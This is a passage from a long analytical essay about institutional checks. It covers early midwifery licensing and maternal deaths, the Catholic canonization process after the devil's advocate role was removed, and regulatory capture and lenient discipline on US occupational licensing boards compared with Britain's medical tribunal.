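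They found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 3% to 12%. Midwives attended only some of these births. If they attended 40%, as they did before the First World War, and the law affected only their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

Several checks support the result. Deaths had not started to fall faster in the years just before a law passed. Deaths from tetanus, influenza, malaria and infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall, though they should have if the states with new laws had simply been getting cleaner or better at fighting disease. Deaths recorded under peritonitis, kidney disease and unknown causes did not rise after licensing, and neither did other deaths among women of childbearing age. A rise could have meant that doctors or midwives who feared blame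 for puerperal fever were writing "peritonitis" on the death certificate and leaving out the birth.

The evidence from cities is less settled. Across 539 cities and towns between 1900 and 1917, licensing was associated with a 19% to 22% fall in maternal deaths. Allowing each city its own long-term trend reduced the estimated fall to 6.7%, which was only marginally significant. The findings on infants were more tentative. The estimated benefit was larger in states with large Black populations, where midwives delivered more of the babies, but separate estimates for white and nonwhite mothers were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

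The census recorded slightly more professional midwives after licensing, though the increase could be due to chance. It did not count the neighbours and grandmothers who helped at one or two births a year, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in deaths came from what midwives learned and how much from untrained women no longer attending births.

### Public benefit and private advantage

The midwifery laws would otherwise support the view that medical licensing mainly served the people already in the profession. Physicians campaigned for the laws, and in some states the physicians' board set the examination for midwives, who were their competitors. Many midwives were Black or immigrants and had little political influence with which to resist. Several states forbade midwives to use forceps or give drugs, and New York, Maryland and West Virginia even banned them from doing internal examinations.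 By 1940 midwives attended only 9% of births.

Studies at the time found more deaths among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too freely and went to births after seeing patients with infectious diseases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors, because midwives sent for them when a birth went wrong, but it gives little support to a campaign that singled out midwives.

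The laws nevertheless seem to have saved mothers' lives. A profession can push for a rule out of self-interest and still be right about the danger. A law shaped less by self-interest might have saved more, for instance by also requiring inspections of physicians' hands and instruments.

Midwifery had some advantages over general medicine. Harm was easy to count and to trace to the person responsible, because a woman usually gave birth at home with a single attendant, and the official figures included deaths up to 42 days later. Much of the skill was also simple to teach. Midwives had to wash their hands, interfere as little as possible, and recognise when to send for a doctor. Deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8%, which suggests that many midwives kept washing when no inspector was there, or that the women who would not have washed had stopped practising.

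The licence was also often easy to obtain. Even the least demanding laws were associated with a fall in deaths of about 5%. Laws that required a midwifery diploma may have done better, but the difference could have been due to chance. South Carolina gave midwives basic lessons, watched each of them deliver four babies, and issued a permit to those who followed the instructions. Such a law improves the skills of people already doing the work. The medical reforms of the same decades required years of college and expensive laboratories, so they were much more likely to keep people out.

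Nobody has comparably good evidence for physicians. An earlier study by the economists Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim found fewer maternal deaths where states regulated physicians more strictly, but it covered only two years, 1920 and 1930. Physicians treat so many conditions, often alongside other specialists, that a change in the death rate is hard to attribute to licensing. The early midwifery result may also not apply to modern midwives. Kiser (2024) found that licensing midwives without nursing training increased American home births by 20% to 30%, with little sign of any effect on health. Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of introducing licences in an unregulated occupation, at a time when many attendants had never learned to disinfect their hands.

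## Canonization without a standing opponent, 1930 to 2026

The Catholic Church was starting to loosen a much older test while American states were introducing examinations for midwives. The 1917 Code of Canon Law had kept the trial of proposed saints, in which the promoter of the faith had to object to every cause. In 1983 John Paul II replaced the trial with a joint inquiry in which nobody explicitly has that duty. Popes have since beatified people several times as fast as before. The dates and numbers only partly support the obvious explanation that nobody was left to object.

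### Historians and lawyers

The trial depended on witnesses. Under the Code, as Gray explains, a document could support testimony but could not be full proof. This suited a candidate who had died recently, but not one long dead, like Joan of Arc. In 1930 Pius XI set up a Historical Section in the Congregation of Rites for causes with no living eyewitnesses. Its historians judged whether the surviving papers were genuine and complete, and its head, the Relator General, could order more searches in the archives. The promoter could still object, but the historians now answered his objections on historical points.

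Pius also dropped the second round of inquiries in these old causes, and in 1969 Paul VI dropped it in the others. A bishop now needed Rome's permission to open the single remaining inquiry. Rome therefore had to decide whether a cause had a solid basis before anyone had collected most of the evidence, and it almost always gave permission. The promoter in Rome also stopped appointing deputies for the dioceses, so the local promoter owed his post to the bishop alone.

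Causes were still slow and expensive. The petitioners had to print a new volume for each of the three debates on a candidate's virtues, and each time they had to wait for the overworked promoter's objections. Peter Gumpel, who worked in the Congregation, complained that these objections sometimes dwelt on irrelevant points and took quotations out of context.

In 1980 the Congregation's members declined to approve a draft law that mostly restated the existing rules. By then the reformers and their opponents were arguing in print. Agostino Amore, then the Relator General, wanted "more history and less law". Fabijan Veraja, an official of the Historical Section, thought the exchange of objections and replies had become an academic exercise that taught little about the candidate. Michele D'Alfonso, an advocate in causes, replied that a debate between opposing sides was the only suitable way to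 reach moral certainty, and that the reformers offered nothing of substance except speed.

All three were recommending their own profession's methods. Piero Serafini, another advocate, proposed a compromise in which two parties would argue for and against a candidate using the historians' methods. To ease the promoter's workload, the Polish bishops suggested appointing several promoters, who could specialise in legal questions, virtues or miracles. Either plan could have kept an official opponent, but the reformers gave most of the promoter's work to a new group of officials called relators.

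### The relator and the promoter after 1983

In the constitution *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* of 25 January 1983, John Paul II wrote that he wanted to meet the needs of experts and the wishes of bishops, who had often asked for a simpler but still sound process. He also wanted to involve bishops more closely in causes, citing the Second Vatican Council's doctrine of collegiality, by which bishops share with the pope in governing the Church. He abolished the 1917 Code's rules on causes, as the Holy See (2007) reminded bishops.

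The petitioners still appoint a postulator, and the bishop's officials still question witnesses. When the records reach Rome, a relator directs the writing of the *positio*, a volume that sets out the evidence on the candidate's life and virtues. Historians examine it if the cause is old or difficult. Theologians vote on it, then cardinals and bishops do, and the pope decides.

| Task | Under the 1917 Code | Since 1983 |
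|---|---|---|
| Preparing the case | The petitioners' advocate, with the promoter's objections attached | A relator, with an outside collaborator whom the postulator proposes |
| Arguing against the candidate | The promoter, throughout the cause | Nobody by explicit duty, though the relator must report problems |
| Checking that the inquiries were lawful | The promoter objected and the advocate replied | The undersecretary of the Congregation |
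| Drafting questions for witnesses | The promoter of the faith | A promoter of justice, whom the local bishop appoints |
| Promoter's part in the verdict | He could not praise a candidate or vote in favour | He chairs the theologians, votes with them and reports to the cardinals |

The present promoter, Alberto Royo Mejía, therefore holds the devil's advocate's title but may vote for a candidate. The head of the Congregation can appoint an additional promoter for a particular cause, but the constitution does not require that person to oppose the cause either.

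Veraja thought the relator had inherited part of the promoter's role as a critic but should stay neutral, checking that the volume was accurate and complete without judging the candidate's virtue. The relator must report obstacles but is also responsible for the volume that presents the candidate. The collaborator must swear not to hide any gap or difficulty, from which Gray infers that the Congregation expects the collaborator to favour the cause. Gray also points out that if the experts all approve, the cardinals may receive a file with no argument against the candidate.

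The theologians and the cardinals form their own views of the evidence, but they do not collect it again. They read the same volume, so they may all miss whatever its writers left out.

More of the old adversarial process survives in the diocese. The promoter of justice can call witnesses whom the postulator did not name, read the whole file, and demand further inquiries before it closes. But the bishop who appoints this official may badly want a local saint. Gray adds that a promoter of justice may have no experience with canonization causes and has no working contact with the promoter in Rome.

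### Why the numbers rose

McCleary and Barro (2022), in *Martyrs and Confessors*, counted beatifications and canonizations, mostly from 1588 onwards. The figures in brackets are yearly averages.

| Period | Confessors beatified | Martyrs beatified | Confessors canonized | Martyrs canonized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before John Paul II | 287 (0.7) | 2,083 (5) | 194 | 153 |
| John Paul II, 1978–2005 | 312 (12) | 1,034 (40) | 81 | 403 |
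| Benedict XVI, 2005–2013 | 95 (12) | 774 (97) | 42 | 2 |
| Francis, 2013 to early 2022 | 78 (10) | 1,322 (165) | 50 | 849 |

Francis's total of martyrs includes 813 people killed at Otranto in 1480, whom he canonized together in 2013. His successor, Leo XIV, held his first canonization in September 2025, for Pier Giorgio Frassati and Carlo Acutis, a teenager who died in 2006.

John Paul II became pope more than four years before he changed the procedure, which allows a rough test of whether removing the opponent caused the rise. Barro and McCleary (2011), in *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*, counted 285 beatifications of confessors from 1590 to the end of 1982, 259 of them before his election. He beatified the other 26 under the old rules, at about six a year. Paul VI had averaged 2.2 a year, and John Paul averaged about 13 from 1983 until his death.

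So more than a third of the increase from Paul VI's rate came while the promoter still had to object to every cause. Because causes take so long, some of the people John Paul beatified just after 1983 had probably faced the promoter too. The test is crude, since 26 is a small number and Paul VI's changes of 1969 may have brought more causes to completion by then. But it shows that a pope who wanted more beatifications could have them while the devil's advocate was still in office.

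McCleary and Barro write that the reform also made beatification easier by cutting the waiting period before a cause could begin from 50 years to five, and the number of miracles required at each stage from two to one. The constitution itself specifies neither the waiting period nor the number of miracles.

Comparing the 50-year wait with the later five-year minimum confuses two different rules. The 50-year wait applied to the debate on virtues, not to the opening of a cause, and the 1917 Code encouraged an early start. If the diocesan inquiry began more than 30 years after the death, the petitioners had to show that fraud or negligence had not caused the delay. The five-year minimum, set by norms the Holy See issued in February 1983, applies to the first petition to the bishop. It is meant to let "the emotions of the moment dissipate", according to the Holy See Press Office (1997). The rules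 therefore let a cause finish decades sooner than before, but not start sooner.

Few causes have depended on the shorter wait. Barro and McCleary found that 13% of confessors beatified before 1983 had been dead for less than 50 years, compared with 16% of those beatified from 1983 to 2009. Without these cases, the average still rises from about 0.6 beatifications a year to nearly 11, so the shorter wait directly explains very little of the increase.

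Requiring fewer miracles probably mattered more. It would have let through any candidate who had one approved miracle and was waiting for another. But that backlog should eventually run out, and ten confessors a year were still being beatified under Francis. Beatifications of martyrs, which require no miracle, rose even faster.

The rise in martyrs is largely due to the Spanish Civil War. In 1936, people on the Republican side killed thousands of priests and members of religious orders. Paul VI held back these victims' causes until 50 years after their deaths, partly because it was hard to tell political killings from martyrdom. John Paul beatified the first of them in 1987. They make up 2,053 of the 3,130 martyrs beatified since he became pope. Excluding them, John Paul still averaged 21 martyrs a year, about four times the earlier rate. But popes usually beatify martyrs in large groups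 (Benedict beatified 498 from the Spanish war in 2007), so there were far fewer decisions than martyrs.

Competition with other churches helps explain where popes found their candidates. Barro and McCleary compared the beatification of confessors in six regions of the world under 38 popes. Since about 1900, popes have beatified more people in regions with more Protestants, other things being equal. In Latin America, for example, an increase of 16.5 million Protestants was associated with 0.04 more beatifications a year, compared with an average of 0.08. Barro and McCleary interpret this as an effort to keep Catholics from converting. But even after allowing for such differences, they found that John Paul and Benedict beatified nine or ten more people a year than their predecessors, so competition cannot account for most of the jump.

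### More saints and worse saints

Barro and McCleary conclude that the two popes had lowered the standard, but their regression cannot establish this. The extra nine or ten beatifications are the part their other variables do not explain, and they could also have come from a larger supply of good candidates or a pope's wish to honour someone in every country he visited. John Paul performed 17% of his beatifications on foreign trips.

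Without the number of causes that failed, it is hard to tell whether the rise in beatifications reflects lower standards. Suppose 20 causes a year used to reach a decision and two succeeded, and that 100 now do and 12 succeed. Beatifications would have risen sixfold, but the success rate only from 10% to 12%. If the number of decisions had stayed at 20, the success rate would now be 60%, and a fall in standards would be much easier to believe.

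Some of the new candidates are people whom the old procedure might have missed because nobody could afford to sponsor them. Laypeople made up 19% of the confessors Francis beatified, compared with 8% before 1800. Members of religious orders made up 32% of the men, down from 80% or more before 1900. About half of the confessors he beatified were women. We would expect these changes if a cheaper procedure had reduced false rejections, but they could also mean that recent popes wanted different kinds of saints. Neither explanation rules out more false acceptances.

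Barro and McCleary have better evidence of a conflict of interest in the beatification of popes. Between 1590 and 2009, popes canonized only two of their predecessors and beatified three others, two of them in 2000. Benedict then waived the five-year wait for John Paul II, under whom he had served for more than two decades, and beatified him in 2011. In a cause like this, the judge, the relator and the promoter may all owe their careers to the candidate, and a standing opponent might have too.

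### Doctors and money

The constitution provides for a board of medical experts, who examine cures and decide whether science can explain them. If they think it cannot, the theologians consider whether the cure was a miracle that came through the candidate's intercession. The doctors thus assess the cure without having to judge the candidate's virtue.

According to Gray, a postulator whose evidence the doctors reject may answer their objections and ask them to re-examine the case. This is reasonable when there is new evidence, but it also gives a weak case another chance. In 2016 the Vatican limited each case to three examinations. It also required at least five votes out of seven, or four out of six, instead of a simple majority.

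The higher threshold can make a large difference. Suppose each of seven doctors, judging independently, has a 30% chance of wrongly finding an ordinary recovery inexplicable. The chance that at least four of them make this mistake is about 13%, but the chance that at least five do is only about 3%. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one wrongly reaches five votes rises to about 8%. The higher threshold also excludes more recoveries that really are inexplicable. If each doctor has an 80% chance of recognising one, the share that pass falls from 97% to 85%. Doctors who read the same hospital records will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

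The petitioners' side still pays for a cause. The postulator manages the donations and pays to print the *positio*, and so, as Gray notes, has a natural interest in making sure it contains the best possible arguments. In 2015 the Italian journalist Gianluigi Nuzzi published leaked papers showing that a papal finance commission had struggled to get accounts for these funds. In March 2016 Francis approved new rules that require each cause to keep proper accounts and the bishop or religious superior behind it to supervise them. The rules also provide for a solidarity fund that can help causes short of money. Later that year the Vatican ordered that the medical experts be paid only by bank transfer.

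These rules make it harder to misuse donations or pay an expert privately. They do less to reduce the advantage of a rich sponsor, who can still pay for years of research and publicity. The bishop or superior who supervises the accounts may also be the person who asked for the cause.

### Josemaría Escrivá

The best-known complaints about the new procedure concern Josemaría Escrivá, the Spanish priest who founded Opus Dei, a Catholic organisation that encourages laypeople to seek holiness through their ordinary work. He died in 1975, his cause opened in 1981, and John Paul beatified him in 1992 and canonized him in 2002. Under the 1917 Code, the debate on his virtues could not have begun until 2025 without a dispensation. But popes granted exceptions, and Thérèse of Lisieux had become a saint about as quickly under the old rules.

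Several people who had known Escrivá said the Church's tribunals had refused to hear them because they were critical of him. They included Miguel Fisac, an architect who had been close to him for nearly twenty years, and María del Carmen Tapia, who had worked in Opus Dei's central offices in Rome. Kenneth Woodward, the religion editor of *Newsweek*, reported that 40% of the testimony came from two men, Escrivá's successor Álvaro del Portillo and del Portillo's assistant. He also reported that Opus Dei members had hinted to bishops in poor countries that donations might depend on a favourable letter.

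Escrivá's supporters called the charge about donations baseless. Flavio Capucci, the postulator, said his team had submitted 16 volumes on Escrivá's life, including the published criticisms. By the supporters' count, the tribunals heard 92 witnesses, most of them from outside Opus Dei and eleven of them former members. Woodward replied that only one was a critic. Both counts could be right, since a former member can still admire the founder. Rafael Pérez, the judge of the Madrid tribunal, said it listened to credible people and not to those who "just want to cause harm".

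A tribunal needs a rule like this, but it is risky for the judge to apply it before hearing the witness. People with a grievance may exaggerate, but they may also be the only ones with a reason to mention a candidate's faults. In Venice, the tribunal that tried Cecilia Ferrazzi heard her enemies, then checked their stories with many other witnesses.

Escrivá's cause met opposition inside the Vatican. Two of the judges withheld their approval, and in 1992 the Italian journal *Il Regno* published the confidential opinion of one of them. He wanted to suspend the cause and objected to its haste, the near absence of testimony from critics, and the file's treatment of Escrivá's relations with Franco's Spain. He also argued that del Portillo, who had been Escrivá's confessor for 31 years, should not have testified. The rejected draft law of 1980 would have barred a candidate's regular confessor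 from testifying.

A devil's advocate might well have made these objections, though the judge who made them did not hold that office. But he was commenting on a finished file, and his colleagues could outvote him. Under the Code, the promoter could add names to the witness list during the inquiry, and the advocate for the cause had to answer the promoter's objections in writing.

Whether an opponent would have changed the result is less clear. About a third of the world's bishops asked for Escrivá's canonization, and John Paul had long supported Opus Dei. The journalist John Allen argues that with the pope on its side, Opus Dei had no need to buy or manipulate the verdict. He concludes that it "may have played hard and fast" but kept to the rules. If he is right, the weak point was the preference of the pope, who judged the case, and the promoter of the faith had always worked for the pope.

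### Mother Teresa

Critics of Mother Teresa, the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity in Calcutta, found it easier to get a hearing. She died in 1997, and John Paul II waived about three of the five years required before her cause could open. In 2001 the archdiocese of Washington took testimony from Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had written a hostile book about her.

Hitchens accused Mother Teresa of giving dying people poor medical care despite receiving very large donations, and of accepting money from the American financier Charles Keating, who was later convicted of fraud. Her defenders replied that her houses were shelters for people nobody else would take in, not hospitals, and that she accepted gifts for the poor without investigating the givers.

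The miracle for Mother Teresa's beatification was also disputed. Monica Besra, a woman from West Bengal, said an abdominal tumour had disappeared in 1998 after she prayed to Mother Teresa. Ranjan Mustafi, a doctor who had treated Besra, said she had a cyst caused by tuberculosis, which months of medicine had cured. The Vatican's medical experts reviewed the records and found no scientific explanation for her recovery. John Paul beatified Mother Teresa in 2003, and Francis canonized her in 2016 after a second approved miracle, the recovery of a Brazilian man with brain abscesses.

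The archdiocese deserves some credit for questioning Hitchens, who was certain to be hostile. But he was only a witness, so he could not read the file, question her admirers or demand a written answer, as a promoter under the Code could. He had also already published most of what he knew. His testimony therefore shows that the inquiry would listen to a famous critic, but doesn't show whether it would find an unknown one.

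### Gray's proposal for a new opponent

Gray wants to restore the argument between two sides without going back to the rules of 1917. He would have the postulator or the outside collaborator present the case for the candidate, and the relator raise the objections. The relator could take over the title of promoter of the faith, since the official who now holds it votes as a judge. Other officials would argue against the legal validity of the diocesan inquiry. He thinks naming who promotes a cause, who opposes it and who judges it would make the procedure clearer without slowing it down.

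The proposal answers Veraja's main complaint, because Gray's relator would be a trained historian and would raise only objections "that correspond to the truth". This restriction might also make the objections more persuasive, since psychologists have found that groups often gain more from a sincere dissenter than from one assigned to disagree. If a relator raised no objections in ten causes and then three in the next, a cardinal who knew this would have reason to take the three seriously.

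But a relator who is allowed to raise no objections can also stop looking for them, and would work for years beside a collaborator who wants the cause to succeed. The old promoter could not give in to that pressure, because he had to object whatever he thought. Gray's relator would also join the cause only after the diocese had finished collecting evidence. To find the witnesses who said nobody would hear them in Escrivá's cause, the Church would need an equally determined promoter of justice in the diocese, and the local bishop would still choose that person.

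## Licensing boards under study, 1962 to 2026

Economists have long suspected that licensing serves the people who already hold licences. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that members of an occupation are almost always the ones who demand a licensing law, and that cheated customers hardly ever do. Plumbers think about plumbing rules every day, but a householder who rarely needs a plumber won't travel to the state capital to oppose a law that adds a few dollars to the bill. So the plumbers get their law and then sit on the board that applies it, where they can make entry harder and keep their own fees up.

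Friedman applied this even to medicine and would have abolished physicians' licences. He thought that patients could learn as much from certification, which would not forbid anyone to practise, and that large medical firms would check their own doctors to protect their reputations.

George Stigler turned the suspicion into a general theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Only the state can keep competitors out by force, and an occupation can offer politicians votes and money in return. He expected occupations to win licensing most easily if they were large, well paid and concentrated in cities, and faced no organised opposition.

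A law can help the public even when its supporters wanted it for their own benefit, as the early midwifery laws did. Researchers testing Friedman's and Stigler's claims therefore have to look at what boards do once they exist and what customers get.

### Who sits on the boards

Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, read the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards in the United States. For 1,515 boards, or 85%, the law requires that most members hold a licence the board issues. A physician on an acupuncture board, for example, did not count towards that majority. Some boards license several occupations, and if only the largest occupational group on each board counts, the figure falls to 1,239 boards, or 69%.

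She also read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that licence holders often had more control than the statutes gave them. Seats for outsiders stayed empty for years, or the people appointed to them didn't attend. New Jersey's court reporting board is supposed to have six members, with no majority from the profession, but at several meetings only two people turned up, both of them licensed, and they made the decisions. In South Carolina, the lay member of the dental board is not allowed to vote on licensing examinations. The boards she read about were only about 5% of the total and had chosen to post their minutes online, so the minutes can't be used to estimate how often such things happen.

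### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

Licence holders who form a majority on a board can shut out competitors. Dentists in North Carolina did this and left an unusually full record of it. By about 2003, salons and mall kiosks in the state were whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the whiteners to stop, many of them warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the whiteners largely stopped. The state's dental law did not mention whitening, and the board never asked a court to decide whether it was dentistry.

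The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, treated the letters as an agreement among competitors to drive out cheaper rivals. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that federal competition law does not apply to a state acting as regulator. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates shares the state's immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be active in the same market. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the board was plainly a state agency, that practitioners had run such boards since licensing began, and that judges were not equipped to determine which agencies had been captured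 by the industries they regulate.

This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. The complaints show what the dentists wanted, and they got it through the letters. The public interest is still open to argument, since an untrained person using bleach can damage gums. But the board collected no evidence about that risk, which it probably would have done if the risk had been its main concern.

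Within about two years, Allensworth reports, other boards faced more than a dozen suits. A telemedicine company challenged a Texas rule that a doctor must first meet the patient in person. A mail-order seller of veterinary drugs sued Nevada's pharmacy board. The ruling did not oblige any state to remove practitioners from its boards. A state could appoint a supervisor, change the membership, or do nothing and risk being sued. Competition law also remedies only false rejection. It can help a teeth whitener whom the board has shut out, but not a patient injured by a dentist whom the board should have removed.

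### Prices and ratings

If Friedman and Stigler were right, stricter rules should raise prices without improving the work. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, tested this using more than a million requests from a website where householders ask tradespeople for quotes. The requests were made over eight months of 2015, for jobs ranging from painting to interior design. States require very different amounts of training for the same job, so the researchers scored the strictness of each state's rules and compared similar requests. Where the rules were stricter, competition was lower and prices were higher. Customers were no more satisfied, judging by their ratings and whether they used the site again. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* used 21 million observations from a home-services marketplace and found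 that licensing cut the rate at which tradespeople took up customers' enquiries by an average of 25%.

Farronato and colleagues also tested whether customers cared about licences. A tradesperson could upload a licence, and a badge appeared next to the quote some days later, once the site had verified it. According to their 2019 draft, the length of the wait was as good as random, so any jump in hiring when the badge appeared would be due to the badge. They detected no such jump, though they did find one after a tradesperson's first review. In a separate survey, fewer than 1% of people who had recently bought such work put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

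Customers may ignore the badge because they assume the state has already kept unqualified people out, so this result may be weaker evidence against licensing than it seems. Of the people surveyed, 61% were sure that the person they hired had a licence.

Uber came closer to providing an experiment, because its software generally sends the nearest driver, licensed or not. In New Jersey, drivers with a New York City licence pick up passengers alongside local drivers who need none. The New York licence cost at least $2,000 and required a fingerprint check and several courses, including one of 24 hours. In Houston, drivers needed a licence until May 2017, when a Texas law removed the requirement. Researchers could therefore take trips where one of the two nearest drivers was licensed and the other was not, and compare passengers' ratings and how often drivers braked or accelerated hard.

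The US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, CLEAR, summarised the results of Jason Hicks's 2022 doctoral dissertation in two reviews. The New Jersey figures come from *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States* (2026), and the Houston figures come from the companion review.

| | New Jersey | Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Trips by licensed drivers | 481,474 | 83,415 |
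| Trips by unlicensed drivers | 983,114 | 80,733 |
| Licensed drivers' ratings | Lower | Higher |
| Licensed drivers' hard braking | Less | More |

The two places had opposite results on both measures. The differences in New Jersey were also tiny, at about 0.05 of a star and less than half a percentage point of hard braking in an early draft of the Uber study. CLEAR rated the causal evidence "low" in both cases, because licensed and unlicensed drivers may differ in ways the study did not measure. The latest version, *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent evidence that licensing improved ratings or driving. Drivers who joined in Houston after the change did as well as those who had held licences, although the two groups differed markedly in age and experience. Uber supplied the data and had an obvious interest in the answer. Jonathan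 Hall worked there at the time of the early draft, though Hicks and his colleague Morris Kleiner were not under contract to the company.

The main objection to all these studies is that a star rating can't detect rare, serious harm. Passengers gave five stars to nearly 86% of American Uber trips in the years the early draft covers, and a fingerprint check is meant to stop assaults, which are far too rare to move an average. Electrical work has the same problem. Suppose strict rules cut the share of jobs that leave dangerous wiring from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, preventing 250 hazards in a million jobs. Most affected householders would not notice the hazard, because bad wiring can work well until it starts a fire. Even if they all noticed at once and gave one star instead of five, the rules would raise the average rating by only 0.001 of a star.

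Farronato and colleagues concede that ratings can miss rare and costly mistakes. Their result is therefore strong evidence about painters and interior designers, whose customers can see what they paid for, and much weaker evidence about electricians. But ratings also miss some of the harm licensing does. If licensing makes electricians too expensive, a householder may do the wiring himself, a danger Friedman raised, and any harm that results won't appear in the ratings.

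### A hearing in Tennessee

The claim that licensing protects the public is stronger if boards remove practitioners who turn out to be dangerous. Allensworth attended disciplinary hearings in Tennessee and wrote about them in *The Licensing Racket* (2025), which argues that boards put up needless barriers to newcomers and then go easy on misconduct by people who already have licenses. The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026) is an extract from the book.

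In July 2019 Allensworth watched a panel of the Tennessee medical board decide whether Michael LaPaglia could practise again. According to *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2025), LaPaglia had pleaded guilty to two federal crimes after selling prescriptions for drugs such as Valium at $300 in cash. He had written them in another doctor's name because he had lost his own authority to prescribe such drugs after an earlier drugs case, for which he was still on probation with the board.

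The lawyer prosecuting LaPaglia told the licensing panel that LaPaglia "did something that was dumb". The panel had copies of both criminal judgments but did not appear to read them. Nobody mentioned his disciplinary record in North Carolina, or a federal appeals court's finding that he had violated a suspect's rights by medically paralysing the man so that police could have him searched for drugs. The panel member who led the discussion was on his second day in the job and had received two hours of orientation. He said he had seen "someone who has a good heart". The panel gave LaPaglia his licence back, with fewer restrictions than he had been under when he sold prescriptions. LaPaglia has since served a federal prison sentence.

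The procedure had an official opponent. Unlike the old promoter of the faith, he could concede most of the argument, and he left out the worst evidence.

A single hearing could be unrepresentative, but the wider figures that Allensworth and Gallagher collect make this less likely. Many complaints against American physicians are groundless, so the fact that only about 2% lead to public discipline means little by itself. But a physician who has paid out on ten malpractice claims still has only a one-in-three chance of being disciplined, which is harder to explain. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* looked at about 2,400 doctors whom boards had disciplined for sexual misconduct and found half still in practice.

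When doctors keep a licence after serious misconduct, hospitals and insurers can look them up in a national data bank that patients are not allowed to see. Many then refuse to employ these doctors or pay for their services, so some end up working in prisons, on American Indian reservations or in cash-only practices. The Practice reports that one in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons has a serious disciplinary record, eight times the rate among the state's physicians generally. The patients affected when a board wrongly lets a doctor keep a licence are therefore mainly those who cannot choose another doctor.

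Self-interest may not explain the leniency. A doctor who trades drugs for sex harms other doctors' reputations, and Allensworth and Gallagher admit they find the sympathy for such people hard to understand. They also give practical reasons for the leniency. Licence fees pay for most boards, and members like low fees, so there is little money for investigations. Boards generally wait for a complaint, and someone who has bought illegal Valium is unlikely to make one. Settlements are also cheaper than hearings. If those are the main causes, a better-funded board of doctors might do nearly as well as a board of outsiders.

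### What stricter boards have in common

Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen tested some of these explanations in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010), which compared state medical boards between 1993 and 2003. Boards disciplined more doctors if they had more members, more staff, or more organisational independence from state government. Neither having more members from outside medicine nor political control of the board's budget made a clear difference.

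The staffing result fits the theory that boards are lenient because they are short of money, but the causation could also run the other way, since a board with more cases needs more staff. More discipline is also not necessarily better discipline, because a state with more bad doctors ought to punish more of them. The result for outside members casts doubt on reformers' belief that a few lay seats will cure the problem. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that nearly every board in the period still had a medical majority, so the study could not show what happens when outsiders can outvote the doctors. A lone lay member may defer to the experts. Their reply is fair, but it leaves them without American evidence for their own remedy, so they turned to Britain.

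### The British tribunal

Doctors controlled Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) from its creation under the Medical Act of 1858 until a series of scandals ended their control in the early 2000s. The worst concerned Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered hundreds of his patients. The public inquiry into the murders found that whenever the GMC had discretion, it put fairness to the doctor ahead of the safety of patients.

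Half of the GMC's governing members are now laypeople, and a separate tribunal service decides serious cases. A tribunal usually consists of a lawyer, another layperson and a doctor, though some have two doctors. It asks in turn what happened, whether the doctor is fit to practise now, and what the penalty should be. Published guidance lists the facts that should count for and against the doctor. Another public body reviews the decisions and can appeal against a penalty it thinks too light. In the United States, only the doctor has a reason to appeal, and a court can strike out a board's penalty but not increase it.

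Allensworth and Gallagher compared 264 Tennessee cases from 2016 to 2020 with 218 British ones from 2019 and 2020. They called a penalty severe if it stopped the doctor practising, even temporarily.

| Cases | Severe penalty, Tennessee | Severe penalty, UK |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 88% |
| Sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Fraud | 63% | 89% |

Tennessee was harsher only on doctors who misused drugs or alcohol themselves, and with just 15 such cases that could be chance.

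The gap is large, but part of it may come from how cases reach the two bodies. GMC officials deal with milder cases themselves, through warnings and agreed changes to a doctor's practice, and send only the serious ones to a tribunal. The Tennessee figures include minor cases that ended in a reprimand. Two regulators could treat the same 100 cases alike, each stopping 50 doctors from practising, and still have different severity rates. If one settled 40 of the milder cases before they reached its tribunal, the tribunal's rate would be 50 out of 60, or 83%, against 50% for the other.

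Tennessee also took serious action against more than twice the share of doctors that Britain did. Allensworth and Gallagher think the state has more misconduct because American doctors can earn more by selling prescriptions or doing unnecessary operations. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true rate of misconduct in either place. The figures for sexual misconduct are the most persuasive because few such cases are minor. A third of the Tennessee doctors found to have committed it could keep working without a break.

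### Whether only peers can judge

Defenders of self-regulation say that outsiders can't tell a reasonable surgical risk from a blunder. Justice Field made much the same point about patients in *Dent v. West Virginia*. Allensworth and Gallagher answer that a British tribunal includes a doctor and can hear expert witnesses, and that most disciplinary cases, such as those about selling prescriptions in a car park, require no medical knowledge.

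The second answer is weaker than it looks. American boards rarely hear cases about competence, partly because members struggle to say how many mistakes make a doctor incompetent. If boards stopped avoiding so many of these cases, they would need more medical expertise than their present caseload requires.

Lawyers control their own discipline even more completely than doctors do, but a study that Allensworth and Gallagher cite found that lawyers often punish professional misconduct more harshly than physicians' or accountants' boards do. Training in how to weigh evidence and apply a rule may matter as much as being an outsider. This is a stronger argument for putting a lawyer on the panel than for replacing doctors with laypeople who have no such training.

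### Revalidation after Shipman

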